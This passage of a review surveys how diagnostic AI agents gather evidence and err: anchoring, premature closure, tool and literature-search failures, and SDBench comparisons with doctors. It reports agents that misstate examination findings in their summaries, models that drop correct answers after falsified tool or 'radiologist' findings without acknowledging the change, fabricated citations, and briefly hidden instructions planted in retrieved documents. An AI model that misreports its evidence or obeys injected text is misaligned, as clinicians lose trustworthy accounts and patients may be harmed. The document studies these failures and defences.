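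A further experiment split the work between two models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, asked the questions and ordered the tests, and GPT-5-mini organised the findings and made the diagnosis. The pair was right in 58% of cases, compared with 52% when GPT-5-mini did both jobs under the same procedure. When the models swapped roles, accuracy fell to 27%. This is good evidence that gathering findings and diagnosing from them are separate skills, since a weak reasoner improved a strong one's results simply by asking more.

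Coverage is only a rough measure of good questioning, because it counts every fact in the file, including irrelevant ones. GPT-5 diagnosed 78% of the exam-style cases correctly while uncovering 31% of their facts. It may have chosen its questions well, or it may have recognised some of the cases, since they came from public exam questions. The simulation also limits coverage, because the simulated patient reveals at most two facts per answer and the cases from ordinary medical records contain 43 facts on average. Even a thorough agent could run out of turns before uncovering them all.

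Schwethelm and colleagues also found that agents could gather much less of the recommended evidence with little change in accuracy. For pancreatitis, they checked whether the agent obtained at least one result in each recommended category of blood test: inflammation, pancreatic enzymes and severity. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 94% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 79% with minimal reasoning but only 47% with high reasoning, because it made about half as many requests. Its accuracy over all 19 diseases, however, rose from 82% to 84%. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3.6 cut the share of pancreatitis cases in which it covered all three categories from 52% to 20%, while its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

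An agent can fail to order a needed test and still reach the right diagnosis. Severity tests do little to identify the disease, so an agent scored only on its diagnosis has little reason to order them. But real patients with pancreatitis need these tests, because they help doctors decide who should go to intensive care.

### Asking in a poor order

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final probability, because multiplying the odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. Hager and colleagues tested whether this held for their models by giving them complete files with the examination, laboratory results and imaging in every possible order. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 points, and the other two models' accuracy on cholecystitis varied by 5 and 8 points. The best order differed between diseases, so no single order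 would have solved the problem. An agent with this weakness could reach a different diagnosis by requesting the same tests in a different sequence.

Order also matters because each result should guide the next request. Shen and colleagues trained one model to choose tests and another to make the diagnosis. On average, the pair reached 93.4% accuracy on the abdominal cases, compared with 84.8% when the tests came in random order. But for diverticulitis, the rarest of the four diseases, accuracy was lower with the trained planner (78.8%) than with random choice (90.4%), perhaps because the planner had learned a routine that suits the common diseases. A standard agent that alternated thoughts and actions scored 74.9%, below random choice, probably because it lacked the trained diagnostic model.

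None of these scores reflect the danger of ordering tests in the wrong sequence. A young woman with abdominal pain should usually have a pregnancy test before a CT scan, because the radiation could harm a fetus. An agent that orders both in the same turn, or the scan first, can still get full marks for its diagnosis.

### The oral examination

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) presents VivaBench, a test modelled on the oral examination that medical students take. The agent first questions and examines the patient, then lists provisional diagnoses with a confidence score for each. Only after that can it order blood tests and scans and give a final diagnosis. This lets the researchers see whether the test results changed the agent's diagnosis. A full run covers 934 cases from published reports.

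The table gives the share of cases in which each model's first choice exactly matched the reference diagnosis.

| Model | Before tests | After tests | Whole case supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 16% | 60% |

The gap between the last two columns overstates the problem. In the stepwise version, a correct diagnosis counts only if the agent also ordered at least one test that supports it. This rule doesn't apply when the model has the whole case. Both columns also count only exact matches. With closely related diagnoses accepted too, the models scored 65% to 75% after tests and 90% to 94% with the whole case. That is still a loss of around 20 points, similar to the one Long and colleagues found.

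Chiu and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure, 90 to inadequate investigation and nine to errors in disease codes. If that sorting is roughly right, the agents rarely failed because they chose the wrong tests. But one failure can have several causes, and an agent that starts with the wrong hypothesis will usually order the wrong tests too. The agents also tended to order unusual investigations, such as genetic tests. The researchers suspect this comes from training on academic material.

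### Misreading a result

Chiu and colleagues' published transcripts show errors that a score would not show. In one, a 63-year-old man had facial drooping, shifting numbness and a blood pressure of 212/123. The agent suspected a brainstem stroke, with a confidence of 0.7. It noted that a CT scan would exclude bleeding and that an MRI would be ideal for detecting a stroke, but it ordered only the CT. When the CT showed no new damage, the agent settled on a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow that leaves no lasting injury. The man had actually had a brainstem stroke.

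The agent read the CT report accurately but gave too much weight to the clear result. Chiu and colleagues cite a sensitivity of about 41% for CT in strokes at the back of the brain, so the scan misses about 59% of them. Suppose the agent's 0.7 was a fair probability of stroke before the scan, and CT never shows a stroke that isn't there. Then out of 100 such patients, 70 have had a stroke, and 41 of those have a clear scan, as do all 30 patients without a stroke. The probability of stroke after a clear scan is therefore 41 out of 71, or 58%, so stroke should still have been the leading diagnosis.

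This error is subtler than the ones Hager and colleagues found. If a model cannot tell a high value from a low one, a simple program could do it instead. But to decide how much a normal result should count, the model must know how often the test misses the disease in this part of the body, and the laboratory or radiology report rarely includes that figure.

### Anchoring

Anchoring often begins with the first list of possible diagnoses, called the differential. In an April 2026 *JAMA Network Open* study, 21 models worked through 29 standard cases and were much better at final diagnoses than at differentials. By the end of a standard case, the model has been given the findings that point to the answer. An agent has to request those findings, and it will do so only if its differential includes a disease they would help confirm or exclude. High accuracy on final diagnoses is therefore weak evidence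 that a model can lead a work-up.

In another VivaBench transcript, the agent became more confident in its first diagnosis despite contrary evidence. The patient was a four-week-old girl who was feeding poorly and having trouble breathing. The agent first suspected heart failure and began by asking whether she sweated or turned blue while feeding, but she did neither. It found crackles in both lungs but no heart murmur or enlarged liver, and it gave heart failure a confidence of 0.7. A blood test for strain on the heart and an ECG then came back normal, and an ultrasound of the heart was unavailable. Her white cell count had doubled over 48 hours. The agent still raised its confidence in heart failure to 0.9 by the end.

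The agent became more certain of heart failure even though most of the results since the provisional diagnosis had counted against it. Chiu and colleagues found a milder form of this throughout, with models tending to raise their confidence in any diagnosis they kept from the provisional list, whether or not it was correct. The models also differed in how readily they dropped a diagnosis. Between the two stages, Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded an average of three diagnoses and kept fewer than one, and its exact accuracy rose by 18 points. Grok 3 Mini discarded 1.6, kept 2.7 and gained five points. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but discarding diagnoses also went along with better final answers within each model.

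A newer model, GPT-5, showed anchoring in a case of scurvy when it worked alone and pursued a nerve disease. The case comes from Microsoft's study of stepwise diagnosis, which appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The orchestrated version of GPT-5 connected the patient's gastric bypass, restricted diet and bleeding gums. These have little to do with nerves, but together they suggest a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to maintain its connective tissue.

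Each of the three facts is easy to overlook. Many people have bleeding gums, and an agent focused on nerves can mistake a gastric bypass for irrelevant history. A nerve disease would not explain the bleeding gums, and an agent that checks its leading diagnosis against every finding might notice this. With orchestration, a separate role can do that check. This single case shows how the error happens, but not how often GPT-5 makes it.

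### Premature closure

An agent can also make a correct diagnosis but end the work-up before finding the cause. In one VivaBench case, a 28-year-old man had sudden, severe pain in the upper abdomen. The agent gave pancreatitis a confidence of 0.7 and a peptic ulcer 0.2, and wrote that an ultrasound was needed to look for gallstones. After blood tests showed very high pancreatic enzymes, it diagnosed pancreatitis with a confidence of 1.0, without ordering the ultrasound or asking what had caused the disease. The cause was an ulcer in the first part of the bowel, which had narrowed the outlet of the pancreas.

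When the agent stopped, it had ranked an ulcer second and had no evidence against it. Chiu and colleagues point out that a routine test for *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium behind many ulcers, could have led to the correct diagnosis. The test is cheap and a positive result would change the treatment, so an agent that followed the stopping rule from the theory of testing would probably have ordered it. A lenient judge might still accept "acute pancreatitis" as correct, even though the man would still have the ulcer that caused it.

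Long and colleagues tried to prevent early stopping with a procedure called REFINE. When the agent is about to finish, a separate step proposes a diagnosis and another checks whether the collected facts support it. If they don't, the checker lists what is missing and sends the agent back to ask about it. REFINE raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy from 41% to 52%, but the model reached 51% with a much simpler method, in which it completed the whole consultation, summarised it, and diagnosed from the summary. For GPT-5-mini, most of the benefit may have come from separating evidence collection from the decision.

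More turns help only up to a point. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy rose steeply over the first few turns and then levelled off, slightly before coverage did. Extra turns alone will not lead an agent to alternatives if it has stopped looking for them.

### A diagnosis that the trajectory does not support

The last error is misreporting the evidence in the explanation. In the stroke case, the agent's summary before the scans listed left-sided facial paralysis, poor coordination on the left, a severe headache and normal sensation in the limbs. The examination had found no facial asymmetry, intact coordination and reduced sensation in the left arm and leg, and the patient had never mentioned a headache. The agent repeated most of these false findings in its final reasoning. It also called the blood results unremarkable, although they included a haemoglobin A1c of 6.8%, which is in the diabetic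 range, and a clotting screen was still pending.

The agent also contradicted itself by concluding that the patient had had a transient ischaemic attack, whose symptoms go away, while listing paralysis and numbness as continuing problems. A doctor who read only the summary would have had little reason to suspect that the examination had found something different. Checking each stated finding against the observations in the trajectory would have exposed the mistakes, and software could partly automate this check.

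Accuracy scores can miss cases where an agent reaches the right diagnosis without evidence for it. VivaBench can catch some of these cases by requiring the agent to have ordered a supporting test. This check is loose, because the test may have come back negative or the agent may have ignored the result.

### How small errors accumulate

Each step of a work-up may be quite reliable and the whole still go wrong fairly often. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is:

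0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

With 95% reliability the figure falls to 60%, and with 99% it rises to 90%.

Real errors are not independent, partly because some patients are harder to diagnose than others. If 90% of cases are so easy that the agent never errs, and it gets each step wrong 20% of the time in the other 10%, its average reliability is still 98% per step. It completes about 91% of all cases without an error, because the mistakes fall on the same few patients. In the hard cases, it makes two mistakes on average and completes only 11% without an error. The agent would look safer overall than the simple calculation suggests, but it would be much more dangerous for anyone with an unusual disease.

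One mistake also makes the next more likely. The agent whose initial hypothesis for the four-week-old was heart failure chose its questions, examinations and blood tests to investigate the heart. Each choice was reasonable if heart failure was likely, so a reviewer who graded the steps one at a time might pass most of them and miss that they all depended on the initial hypothesis. Using the same model as a checker may not help either, since it could easily start from the same hypothesis.

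However, a work-up with an error in it can still end in the right diagnosis, because later evidence may repair the damage. Take the stroke case again, and suppose that the agent wrongly lowered the probability of stroke to 10% after the CT, when it should have been 58%. If an MRI then showed a result with a likelihood ratio of 20, the agent's probability would rise to 69%, compared with 97% for an agent that had read the CT properly. Both would treat the patient for a stroke. A weaker finding, with a ratio of 2, would take the first agent only to 18% and the second to 73%, and the early mistake would still decide the outcome. (The 10% and the two ratios are invented.)

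Strong evidence can therefore outweigh an earlier misjudgement, unless the agent has ruled the disease out completely. Keeping the original result in the conversation also helps, because the agent can reread it. When Hager and colleagues' models ran short of context space, the software replaced each result with the model's own summary, so the model lost any finding the summary left out unless it requested that finding again.

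Most importantly, the agent itself has to order the test that would correct its first mistake, but that mistake often removes its reason to order the test. The agent in the stroke case named MRI as the ideal test before it ordered the CT. After deciding that the attack was transient, it ordered cholesterol, haemoglobin A1c and a clotting screen to look for risk factors, and gave its final diagnosis without the MRI.

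## What happens when an imaging tool or a literature search misleads the agent?

An agent that reasons soundly can still reach the wrong diagnosis if a tool gives it a false finding. The risk depends partly on how the agent learns what a scan shows.

In most of the evaluations described so far, a radiologist has already examined the images and the agent reads the report. The main danger is that the agent gives the report the wrong weight, as it did with the clear CT in the stroke case. Other agents call an image-analysis model, which returns a finding, a score or the outline of an organ, and perhaps nobody has looked at the scan. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists several ways this can fail: the agent may choose the wrong tool, enter bad settings, use the wrong series of images or accept a badly drawn outline.

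Some agents inspect the images themselves, scrolling through a full scan in ordinary viewing software. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) required such agents to answer questions and record where in the scan the evidence was. On lung cancer scans, GPT-5.5 scored 55% when only its answers were graded, but 3% when the evidence also had to be right. On brain tumours, which stand out more, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% on both measures. An agent that cannot find a tumour is also unlikely to notice when a tool has marked the wrong spot.

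### How imaging agents work

*CT-Flow* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to CT software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The agent repeats the usual cycle of thought, action and observation. Its tools load a scan, give an overview of the whole scan, show single slices, and measure distances, densities and organs. To size a lung nodule, for example, an agent might load the scan, look for bright spots in an overview image, open the slice that shows the nodule best and measure its diameter.

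The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use these tools. It answered 69% of multiple-choice questions correctly on 3D-RAD, an existing set of questions about CT scans, compared with 49% before training. The 41% improvement in the paper's abstract appears to be this same gain in relative terms. Both versions had the tools, so the comparison measures the effect of training. The tools' contribution is clearer for GPT-5.2, which scored 8 points higher on 3D-RAD with the tools than with a fixed set of slices.

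On the team's own test, CT-FlowBench, the tools were less clearly useful. GPT-5.2 gained 14 points from them, but the untrained 8-billion-parameter model lost 3. Hulu-Med, a medical model that used no tools, scored 47%, ahead of the best tool-using model at 44%. The untrained small model also called a nonexistent tool about once per case. Software can easily catch that error, but a wrong finding from a valid call is harder to catch.

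*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a similar agent for chest X-rays. GPT-4o runs the loop and can call specialised models that classify 18 kinds of abnormality, answer questions about the image, outline organs, locate a named finding or draft a report. On 2,500 six-choice questions based on published cases, MedRAX scored 63.1%, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone.

In one published example, a user asks MedRAX to mark the main disease on an X-ray. The classifier returns "effusion", fluid around the lung, at 95%, and "atelectasis", a partly collapsed lung, at 86%. The agent picks effusion and asks another tool to locate it. Because the second tool is asked only to locate an effusion, its answer is weak evidence that there is one. Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no robust way to measure uncertainty and sometimes struggles when its tools contradict each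 other.

### Treating a finding as certain

A classifier's score of 95% equals the patient's probability of disease only if someone has calibrated the classifier on similar patients. In an invented example, 10% of patients have pneumonia, and an X-ray tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 who don't have it. The probability of pneumonia after a positive finding is therefore 90 out of 270, or 33%.

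An agent that records the finding as a fact puts the probability of pneumonia at 100%, but two out of three patients it diagnoses this way do not have it. If a second, independent tool with the same accuracy found nothing, the probability should fall from 33% to 6%, but the agent would stay at 100%.

### When the tool is wrong

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested whether agents give up a correct answer when a tool contradicts it. Four Claude models first answered yes-or-no questions from a radiology image alone. The researchers then gave each model a false finding, either through an analysis tool it could call or in a written comment attributed to a radiologist, and had it answer again. The table covers only the cases each model first answered correctly.

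| Model | Cases | Gave up the correct answer after a false tool finding | Gave it up after a false "radiologist" comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

This was a pilot with only 20 questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The newer models' apparent resistance to the tool may also come partly from not using it. Sonnet 5 never called the tool in seven of its 15 cases, and it abandoned its answer in three of the eight where it did. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. It seems to have mostly ignored the tool, and an agent that does so will also ignore correct findings.

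Deferring to a radiologist is often sensible. If a model is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a radiologist 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the radiologist is right in 86% of their disagreements. The models had no way to determine that every comment in the experiment was false. The experiment also doesn't show that the word "radiologist" made the difference, because the comment was also ordinary text in the conversation, whereas the tool's finding was structured data.

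The models' explanations are harder to defend, because a judge model found that almost none acknowledged a conflict and most cited the image as the reason for the new, wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm kept their normal curve. After the false comment, it described overexpanded lungs and a flattened diaphragm, without mentioning the change.

False findings can mislead doctors too. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

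Having tools to check a claim may help an agent resist a false one. In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with ten tools to write chest CT reports by working through a checklist. They added a false hint to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification". The agent kept 84% of the findings it had originally got right, compared with 59% for CT-Chat, the model that writes its first draft. When a hint changed a finding, the agent acknowledged this in its report or working 37% of the time, while CT-Chat never did. The models in Roy and colleagues' radiologist condition had no analysis tool to check the comment. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the models and the wording of the claims, so this is only a possible explanation.

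### When two tools disagree

Calling a second tool helps only if the agent can judge which tool to trust when they disagree. Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, gave an agent two medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays. When the two disagreed and one was right, MedRAX's method chose the right answer 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for picking a tool at random. Over all the questions, it scored 69.6%, slightly below the 70.2% that the better tool scored alone.

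An agent that doesn't know the tools' track records has to judge them by how their answers look. In one example, a simpler agent chose the wrong tool, probably because that tool's answer came with a more detailed analysis. Huai and colleagues therefore trained an agent by letting it trust different tools and rewarding it for correct final answers. It scored 73.8% overall, better than either tool, but resolved only 63.8% of the conflicts between tools correctly.

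### Searching the literature

To search the literature, the agent writes a query from what it knows about the patient. A search engine retrieves passages that seem to match, and the model selects some to use in its reasoning. In *MEDDxAgent* (Rose, Hung and colleagues, 2025), a coordinating model writes the query from the patient's profile and the current differential. A retrieval agent cuts the query to at most three keywords, searches Wikipedia or PubMed (a database of medical papers) and summarises the results. Another agent can look up similar past patients and their diagnoses.

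Rose and colleagues measured what each kind of material added when GPT-4o had the patient's full profile. The table shows how often the model's first choice was correct, with 100 patients in each group.

| Material added | Respiratory disease | Skin disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 68% | 46% |
| PubMed | 69% | 68% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 69% | 69% | 45% |
| Five similar patients | 96% | 62% | 79% |

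Searching the literature made almost no difference, probably because GPT-4o had already learned most of what the summaries contained. Showing the model similar patients' cases helped greatly with respiratory and rare diseases. However, the respiratory cases were synthetic and covered only 49 diseases, so a close match would often have had the same diagnosis. A clinic may not have cases that match its patients so closely. The skin cases differed more from one another, and the examples seem to have distracted the model.

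In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), eighteen medical experts checked the passages that a standard search retrieved for 200 medical questions, and then checked two models' answers. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct fell from 68% without the search to 62% with it.

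Irrelevant passages can keep a model from using what it already knows. When the search missed a fact that an answer needed, Llama-3.1-8B included that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% when it answered without searching. A diagnostic agent could therefore do worse with a search that returns five articles on the wrong disease than with no search.

Kim and colleagues then improved the query and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. The new version was more accurate on average than the standard search for all nine models they tested. On real dermatology cases, it raised the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from Llama-3.1-8B by 10.5 percentage points over no search. On medical exam questions, however, the two strongest models did no better with the new search than from memory. A strong model may still need to search for drugs or guidelines that are too recent to have been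 in its training data.

A citation can also make a poor answer look well supported. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B cited were relevant to the question. Both models also cited references that the search had not returned. In a sample of these, researchers could not confirm that 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's existed. *RAG-X* (2026) found a 14% gap between how often medical answers appeared successful and how often the retrieved evidence supported them. A program can check that a cited paper exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it.

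### Outdated and false sources

A relevant source can be wrong, and models often repeat plausible errors. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the search results that 14 general-purpose models received for factual questions. They replaced the right answer with one that used to be correct or was easy to confuse with it, such as a former head of government. The models repeated the false answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Without searching, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer after reading the altered results. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did better but still repeated about half of the false answers.

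These were not medical questions, but medicine has many facts of this kind, such as outdated doses or treatments that newer guidelines have dropped. The agents seldom warned the user. In the search and calculation tasks, only 4% of the answers that repeated false content mentioned a problem, even though doubts about the result had appeared in some models' reasoning.

Retracted papers may be especially troublesome because they were once respectable evidence, and copies and citations of them still circulate. PubMed labels them, but an agent that receives only a summary of the abstract may never see the label. None of these experiments tested retracted papers, so how often agents rely on them is unknown. The software could check whether each paper has been retracted before passing it to the model.

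Someone could also publish a convincing but false article for agents to retrieve, or hide text in a document to make the model follow it as an instruction. Searching only vetted sources reduces both risks. The software should also never treat anything it retrieves as a command, and should limit what the agent can do without a person's approval.

### Defences and the evidence for them

One defence is to give the agent each tool's error rate. Yang and colleagues tried a simple version by labelling search results as low or high reliability and telling six models to consider the labels. A "low" label reduced the use of false answers only from 75% to 70%. Using separate code to combine the error rates, as in the earlier pathology experiment, may work better than leaving the model to weigh them.

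The error rates must also come from patients similar to those the agent is diagnosing. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested six X-ray tools on several datasets. The tool CheXagent was 81% accurate on X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV, but 50% accurate on a Vietnamese set. A single accuracy figure would have misled an agent in at least one of those places.

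Consulting several tools has better support. Across six datasets, the best single tool in Gan and colleagues' study averaged 74.7% accuracy, and a majority vote averaged 77.6%. A model trained to combine the tools, and to overrule the majority when it was wrong, reached 82.2%. Most of the benefit came from the first three tools. But a vote among six tools can tie, and its accuracy fell to 70.9% when a tie counted as disease.

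Agreement between tools is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. In the pneumonia example, a positive finding from a second, independent tool would raise the probability from 33% to 69%. If the second tool had been trained on the same flawed images and always repeated the first one's errors, the probability would stay at 33%. Likewise, two articles that rely on the same study count as one source.

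The agent can also check a tool's finding against the original image. When Roy and colleagues told their models to do this, Haiku 4.5 gave up 50% of its correct answers after a false tool finding, down from 83%. The share fell from 43% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20% to zero for Sonnet 5. The samples were too small to be sure of the effect, and the check depends on the model being able to read the image. The lung cancer results suggest that models often can't read full scans.

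Software can check the text records that an agent retrieves. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents faulty responses from a patient-record system, including out-of-date results and results for the wrong patient. The agents failed 32% to 68% of the tasks that they could complete when the tools worked. The researchers added a program that checks whether a result is final and belongs to the right patient, and reads the record again if necessary. This raised success on those tasks by 14 to 47 percentage points. Written advice on handling faults was less effective. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, succeeded in 70% of the faulty tasks with no help, 69% with advice and 92% with the program.

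Some models made more harmful changes to the record when they used the program. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number rose from 125 to 174 in 202 tasks that required a change. An agent that can only read the record could not make these changes.

When sources still conflict, the agent can refer the case to a clinician. Gu and colleagues recommend that radiologists review all of their system's tool use and diagnoses, but they didn't test how well this works. The models in these experiments rarely mentioned a conflict, so an agent cannot be relied on to ask for help. It would be safer for the software to compare the tools' findings and make the referral itself. The radiologist should probably read the scan before seeing the tools' findings, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment.

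Referral can also take up a lot of radiologists' time. Suppose two independent tools, each as accurate as the one in the pneumonia example, read all 1,000 X-rays. They would disagree on 306, so a radiologist would have to read nearly a third of the X-rays. Both tools would be wrong about another 37 patients, 36 of them healthy and one with pneumonia, and these X-rays would not be referred because the tools agreed. One tool alone would have made 190 errors. If the two tools tended to make errors on the same X-rays, the radiologist would have fewer to read, but more errors would go unreferred.

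## What did the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark find about agents and doctors?

The doctors in Hager and colleagues' study read complete files, so their score doesn't measure how well they would have gathered the evidence themselves. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, puts doctors and agents through the same process. Both start from a short summary, send their questions and test orders to the same simulator, and are measured on their accuracy and the cost of their tests.

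Nori and colleagues released the first results in June 2025, and *Science* published an updated study on 22 October 2026. In both versions, the agents diagnosed far more of the cases than the doctors. It is less clear whether the doctors had a fair chance, or whether the agents would do as well with ordinary patients.

### The journal cases

The 304 cases come from the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a *New England Journal of Medicine* series on puzzling patients. Nori and colleagues took consecutive cases, so they could not pick the ones that suited their system. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour.

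The researchers kept the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, hidden from the development team and ran nothing on them until they had settled their methods. They never trained a model on the other 248 cases, but they could still have adjusted the system's instructions to fit those cases, and the hidden cases are a check on that.

Each SDBench case opens with a summary of two or three sentences. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that no patient had ever come to see him "with a nice summary". The SDBench summaries are much shorter than an exam vignette, but they can include test results that a doctor meeting the patient for the first time would not have. One describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure, then adds that imaging showed opacities in the lungs and that his hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) was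 56.9%.

### Scoring and pricing

The judge model, OpenAI's o3, reads the whole case file and scores each diagnosis on a five-point scale:

- **5:** the same as the reference diagnosis in clinical terms, or a more specific version of it, with nothing unrelated added
- **4:** the right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong
- **3:** the right general category, with a major error in the cause, the site or another critical detail, or with an unrelated diagnosis added to a correct one
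- **2:** only a superficial resemblance, such as a different disease from the same category
- **1:** no meaningful overlap

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

The physicians who checked the judge agreed with it on 107 of 112 diagnoses. Cohen's kappa was lower for the agent's answers than for the doctors', but this difference matters little because, with so few disagreements, a single diagnosis changes kappa noticeably. A more serious concern is that the judge and the best agent both ran on o3, which could have made the judge lenient toward the agent's answers. If it had been, the physicians should have found wrong answers that it had accepted, but most of the disagreements were over answers it had marked too strictly.

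To price a work-up, a language model translates each order into the billing codes that American hospitals use, and software looks up those codes in a large health system's 2023 price list. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated prices for the rest. Each visit for questions and examination adds $300. Nori and colleagues call the totals first-order approximations and list some costs the totals omit, including doctors' time writing reports, machine upkeep and patient travel. They argue that the comparison still holds because the same prices apply to agents and doctors.

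That is a reasonable answer for the tests themselves, but SDBench stops counting costs once the agent or doctor gives a diagnosis, right or wrong. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis could lead to useless treatment, another admission and more tests. Weak models and doctors who guess early therefore look cheap in SDBench.

### The 2025 results

The researchers recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors typed their requests into a chat window and had no time limit, but they could not use search engines, language models or other outside sources. Together they gave 764 diagnoses on the 56 hidden cases. On average, a doctor asked 6.6 questions, ordered 7.2 tests and spent 11.8 minutes on a case.

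| 2025 | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is the orchestrator described earlier, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. The agents' figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' figures cover only the 56 hidden ones. This difference does not explain the gap, because the agents tended to do slightly better on the hidden cases than on the full set. The most accurate doctor reached 41%, below GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then.

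According to Microsoft's abstract, MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the doctors and cut costs by 20% compared with them and by 70% compared with plain o3. Those savings came from the version with a budget. Without a budget, MAI-DxO's tests cost 60% more than the doctors' tests.

The 85.5% comes from running several panels independently on the same case and having another panel choose the best of their answers. The cost covers every test that any of the panels ordered, with duplicates charged once. Compared with a single panel, this method gave about 11 more correct diagnoses in 304 cases, and each additional correct diagnosis cost roughly $68,000 in extra tests. A real patient would have to undergo all of those tests, including any that only one panel ordered.

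Plain models that spent more tended to be more accurate. Those that ordered few tests diagnosed 30% to 50% of cases correctly, while the best ones reached 70% to 79% at $4,000 to $7,900 a case. Doctors showed the same tendency, but with more variation. Even a model that knows a great deal of medicine seems to need evidence from tests.

MAI-DxO may not need to order tests in batches. The agents could request up to three tests at a time, while the doctors made one request at a time. When the researchers limited MAI-DxO to one request at a time on the 56 hidden cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. The theory of testing would predict this, since an agent that sees each result before ordering the next test can skip tests that the result has made pointless. Nori and colleagues kept the batches in their main results because doctors usually order several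 tests together, which spares patients repeated needles and waits. Their prices do not include those burdens.

### The 2026 results

For the *Science* paper, the researchers tested GPT-5, let doctors use textbooks and the internet, and added a set of emergency cases. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, gives the costs and the results for GPT-5 from the authors' manuscript. The doctors' scores also appear in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). These are the results for the 304 journal cases:

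| 2026 | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, without references | 22% | – |
| Doctors, with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO on a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The agents' advantage over doctors shrank from about four times to a little over two, mainly because the doctors could now use references. They were right in 36% of cases with references, compared with 22% without. They may also have investigated more, since their average bill was about 60% higher than that of doctors in the 2025 study, though the two figures come from different versions of the research.

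With a budget, the orchestrator's work-ups cost less than half as much as those of the doctors with references, but the version behind the 83% headline cost 15% more than the doctors did. Reuters' report that work-ups cost less when the orchestrator designs them is therefore true of the budgeted version but not the 83% version. The highest accuracy and the lowest cost come from different settings. The budgeted setting is arguably more impressive, because it was only about two percentage points less accurate.

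### What the panel added to the model

Without the MAI-DxO panel, GPT-5 scored about 43 points higher than the doctors with references, and MAI-DxO added another 4.3 points. Roughly nine-tenths of the lead therefore comes from the language model, which other developers can use without Microsoft's software.

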